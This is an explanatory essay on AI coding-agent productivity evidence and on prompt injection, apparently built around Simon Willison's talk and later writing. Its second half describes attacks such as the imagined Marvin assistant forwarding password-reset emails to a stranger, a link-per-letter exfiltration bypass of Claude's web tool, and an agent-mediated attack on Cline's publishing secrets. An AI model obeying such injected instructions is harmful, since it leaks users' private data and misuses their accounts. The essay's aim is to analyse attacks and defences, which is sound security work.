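*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they already worked on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

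This doesn't mean that Willison was slower too. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards. Willison's example was a short script, written from scratch, that used features he would have had to look up. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings or to later models. But the developers they studied felt faster even though they were slower, so Willison's feeling of being four or five times as productive is weak evidence that he was.

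In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial to test whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both margins of error include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put some people off.

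Studies of whole companies support Willison's point that writing code is only part of the job. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Coding became more productive, but output didn't rise to match. For agents, the cause was code review, which took longer and sent more changes back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises a study by Mert Demirer and two colleagues in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. Those developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

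According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some randomised workplace experiments found no significant effect on the number of code changes developers complete, while others found a significant rise. The results are hard to compare partly because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 productivity indicators in the literature, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

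The largest estimate comes from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. He makes the strong assumption that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

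Newer models seem to help more. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot covered only one task, speeding up a training script, and nobody did it without AI.

### The turning points

Willison's own account changed much more than the measurements did. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, but Willison didn't rely on it at first because it needed too many corrections to save him time. With Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, it usually got things right on the first attempt. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, improved similarly with the GPT-5.1 models. By November 2026 he doubted that he would ever go back to typing most of his code by hand. The 8% calculation no longer describes his work because it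 covered only help with typing, and agents now also test programs and track down bugs.

Many programmers describe the same change. Willison collected several accounts, including Andrej Karpathy's, which said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been a sceptic, complained that he couldn't say how much better they had become without sounding like a salesman. In *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Adam Tornhill says he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades. These programmers are experienced, and several had previously been unimpressed, but they are reporting impressions, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Willison was also collecting posts about a change he already believed in.

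The change may have felt more sudden than it was. Willison says the new models were only incrementally better, and that many people first tried them properly during the December holidays, so a lot of programmers discovered several months of progress in the same fortnight. A small improvement can also make a big practical difference. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If a failed attempt is worthless, delegating saves time on average only when the agent succeeds more than half the time. An agent that improves from 45% to 60% therefore goes from wasting time to saving it.

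Willison's second turning point came with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. In one example of what such persistent models can do, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. The third turning point came in the autumn. In September he had reassured an audience that designing a fun game was still a job for humans, but Opus 5.5 proved him wrong. Within a month, he told it to make a boring strategy game "a LOT more fun", and it did so after 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing. He hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth turning point.

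O'Shei (2026), in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, objects that this imposes a neat story on a year of routine improvements. He would reserve the term "inflection point" for changes that alter how people design software, and he suggests asking which failures have stopped happening. There is a good case for November 2025 by that standard, since Willison no longer had to correct his agent constantly. The case for the autumn is weaker, because making better games is a new ability and doesn't show that an old failure has stopped.

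Willison now thinks that Fable 5.2 can build any piece of software that he can imagine and describe clearly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, is less impressed. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Both views can be right, because Willison chooses the job, knows what a good result looks like and sends back what he doesn't like, more or less as he advised in 2023.

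## Prompt injection: the problem the talk called unsolved

Willison closes the talk with security. His first example is an app that translates users' text into French by adding it to the end of the developer's prompt, which asks for a translation. A user types a request to skip the French and rewrite a sentence in the voice of an 18th-century pirate. The model does so and returns the result in the data format the developer specified, so the rest of the app would treat it as an ordinary translation.

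That attack does little damage, because the user has only fooled a translator. Willison's other example is Marvin, an imaginary assistant that can read and change its owner's email. A stranger emails Marvin and asks it to find messages about password resets, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. If Marvin obeys, the stranger may be able to take over the owner's other accounts, even though the owner only received an email. Marvin is dangerous because it can read and act on private data, and anyone can email it. Willison called such assistants "inherently gullible" and said nobody yet knew how to fix the problem.

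### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites send commands to a database in the language SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in what a visitor typed, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately from the command and leave a gap in the command where the text belongs. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so nothing the visitor types can change it.

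A language model has no such gap, because it receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix.

Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), object that attackers can include the markers too. An app can strip out forged markers, but the real ones influence models less than developers would like. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models infer a passage's source largely from its style. In their tests, which Willison described in June 2026, attacks that imitated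 a model's own reasoning worked 61% of the time. Rewording the attacks in a different style without changing their meaning cut that to 10%.

Ignoring every instruction in a document wouldn't work either. A programmer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger may have written.

### Injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreakers usually do this in their own conversations, whereas prompt injection targets an application that somebody else built, and the victim is often a third person. The stranger in the Marvin example asks for nothing a model would normally refuse, since forwarding email is part of an email assistant's job. In an interview with the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, Willison separates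 moderation, which stops a model saying bad things, from security, which stops an attacker making it leak data or misuse its tools.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are related because both involve text overriding what a developer wanted. Willison described a jailbreak paper from the previous week whose attacks on openly licensed models also worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT. He asked how anyone could expect to beat prompt injection given that result.

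### The lethal trifecta

Willison had been pessimistic from the start. Two early posts in his series *Prompt injection* are titled *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* and *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. In June 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advised users not to give a single agent three abilities at once: reading private data, taking in text that strangers may have written, and sending information to the outside world. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the user's data.

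Marvin has all three. If Marvin could read email but not send anything, the stranger could still fool it but wouldn't receive the messages. Willison listed 17 products in which people had demonstrated attacks of this kind, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The companies fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. They can't do the same for a user who connects an email tool from one company to a web tool from another.

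The rule is meant to prevent data theft, so an agent can follow it and still do other harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files can wreck a project even if it has no way to send data out. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel considers the trifecta helpful for limiting damage but not a complete defence, because attacks have worked with only two of its parts present.

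### Making attacks rare

Optimists think companies can train models and build filters until successful attacks are rare enough to accept. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and employers still let them read email. Without an AI filter, the check is often a tired person clicking "OK". In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate model reviews an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked 89%.

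The system cards, which are safety reports that companies publish with new models, also show fast progress. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the figures for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models for several companies.

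| Model, 2026 | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's own indirect attacks, average per attempt | 0.21% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%) |
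| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) |

The two companies' Gray Swan figures come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show whose model is safer. The table does show that a model's resistance can vary widely by task. In February, the same Claude model resisted every attack in coding but did poorly when it operated a screen.

Willison objects to percentages, arguing that 95% is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying. Even a 0.21% success rate adds up when an attack costs almost nothing to send. As an illustration, a criminal who emailed an attack with that success rate to 100,000 assistants would trick about 210 of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of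 a breach in real use. Real attackers might do worse than OpenAI's automated attacker, or they might do better because they can study a particular target.

The bigger worry is that a defence can look good until someone attacks it seriously. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison wrote about in November 2025, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. A September 2026 study of production agents likewise found that agents could resist plain injected commands without resisting all forms of injection.

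Many deployed agents also run on weaker models than the ones companies advertise. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five models by replaying 43 real attacks that outsiders had hidden in text on GitHub. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed the hidden instructions, which it did eight times. Small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new bug report.

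Stricter instructions can block more attacks, but they can also make an agent complete fewer legitimate requests. *CARI* (2026) hid attacks in the error messages that coding agents read when a test fails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a general warning about misleading messages, 94.7% of attacks still succeeded. A detailed policy banning risky kinds of action cut this to 6.0%, but the share of comparable harmless requests that the agent completed fell from 100% to 60.7%. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the policy cut successful attacks from 66.0% to 11.3%, but completed harmless requests fell from 88.7% to 20.7%, too few for the agent to be useful.

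### Limiting what an agent can do

People who favour system design assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, so they want ordinary code, which an email can't persuade, to decide what the agent may do. A 2025 paper on design patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues requires that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest of its six patterns, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so hostile text in a retrieved document can't reach it. This suits a help desk with ten standard requests but rules out most of what people want from Marvin.

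CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, allows more. Suppose you ask Marvin to forward the latest invoice to your accountant.

1. One model sees only your request and writes a short program: find the invoice, look up the accountant in your contacts, send it.
2. When the program needs a detail from an email, a second model reads the email and extracts it. This model has no tools.
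3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, it checks a policy, such as never sending private files to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

A hostile email can fool the second model into extracting the wrong detail, but it can't add a step to the program. In the researchers' tests, an agent completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The strict policy in *CARI* caused a much larger loss, though the two tests use different tasks. Someone also has to write the policies, and the policies will sometimes be wrong.

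Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, applied a related idea to coding agents. Normally an agent that can name a file can change it. In their system, an agent also needs explicit permission for each resource, and it gets only the permissions its subtask requires. Injected actions succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the other arrangements. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five programming tasks.

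Guarantees of this kind are only as good as the rules. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into a new web address. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul bypassed this limit with a site that had a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had denied the agent that sorted its bug reports access to the passwords for publishing software. But that agent shared stored files with the system that did have them, and the researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could go through the agent to reach that system. Cline was slow to respond, and someone published an unauthorised version of its product.

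Design defenses are also better at preventing harmful actions than false answers. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data, but OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can still make the answer wrong. If someone paid a fake invoice because of a false summary from Marvin, they would lose money even though Marvin had taken no forbidden action.

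### Living with the risk

David C thinks prompt injection may never go away, whereas SQL injection mostly has. He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that a less trusted person can trick into using its powers for them. He argues that filters and training can lower the risk but not remove it, so organisations should log what their agents do, watch for failed attempts and limit the damage from successful ones. He advises against using an LLM in any system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

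He still recommends design as the main protection. One rule he likes, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't forward your email, so Marvin shouldn't be able to while reading the stranger's message. He therefore disagrees with the designers more about how much protection a design can guarantee than about what to build.

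eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI similarly warned that attacks on Atlas, its browser agent, were unlikely to disappear soon. The admission is notable because OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying the opposite. But it came before the improvements of 2026, and the results for Opus 5 and Astra are better than the warning would probably have led readers to expect.

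The argument that prompt injection is permanent is based on current models, which don't separate instructions from data. This doesn't prove that no useful design could. David C says only that there is a good chance the problem will never have a proper fix. His practical advice applies either way, because companies are already putting agents into products. He fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves against SQL injection.

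### Willison's view in 2026

Willison's view is closest to the designers'. In March 2026 he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they don't behave the same way every time, and wanted his coding agents to run in a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can reach). By June he conceded that training was making attacks much harder. Fernando Irarrázaval had invited people to try to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6 by emailing it, and 6,000 attempts had failed. Willison still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

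In August, Anthropic reported that an outside firm had attacked its newest models in auto mode 720 times, using 72 scenarios, without success. An Anthropic employee joked that the company should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He had reason to be cautious, because even if the 72 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a total failure rate across that many would be compatible with about 4% of attacks working.

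Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It got Claude Code to run a harmful file hidden among harmless ones, and in a few runs auto mode then blocked Claude's attempt to shut the malware down. A reader pointed out that this wasn't really prompt injection, since Claude never followed a malicious instruction, and Willison agreed. The attack suggests that resisting injected commands won't be enough to make agents safe.

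Willison doesn't always follow his own advice. He runs coding agents with few restrictions, and says that this worries him. In October 2025 he gave a talk to fellow enthusiasts called *Living dangerously with Claude*. That December, while still "deeply skeptical" of agents that control a browser, he let one search his Cloudflare account settings as he watched closely. It found what he needed in under two minutes. Each uneventful session makes the next one feel safer. Rehberger compares this to the normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations get used to breaking safety rules, a process partly blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

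Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026. In his September keynote, he acknowledged that the scenario in which attackers hijack agents and cause real economic damage "hasn't really played out". This is some evidence for the optimists, but it is hard to tell whether the defences worked, attackers found easier targets, or everyone has been lucky.

### What a solution would look like

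A good test would use an agent that has all three parts of the trifecta and does useful work. It would give independent attackers full details of the defence, months to break it and a large cash prize if they succeeded. If none of them did, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one, the optimists would have strong evidence that the risk was low enough for most purposes.

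That still wouldn't match the fix for SQL injection, which programmers trust because they can explain why no input gets through. To match it, someone would have to show that untrusted text can't make an agent go beyond what its user has authorised, however an attacker words it. The agent would also have to remain useful enough to read and answer its owner's email. CaMeL comes close for some kinds of action, with modest drawbacks, but nobody has done it for an assistant as free to act as Marvin.
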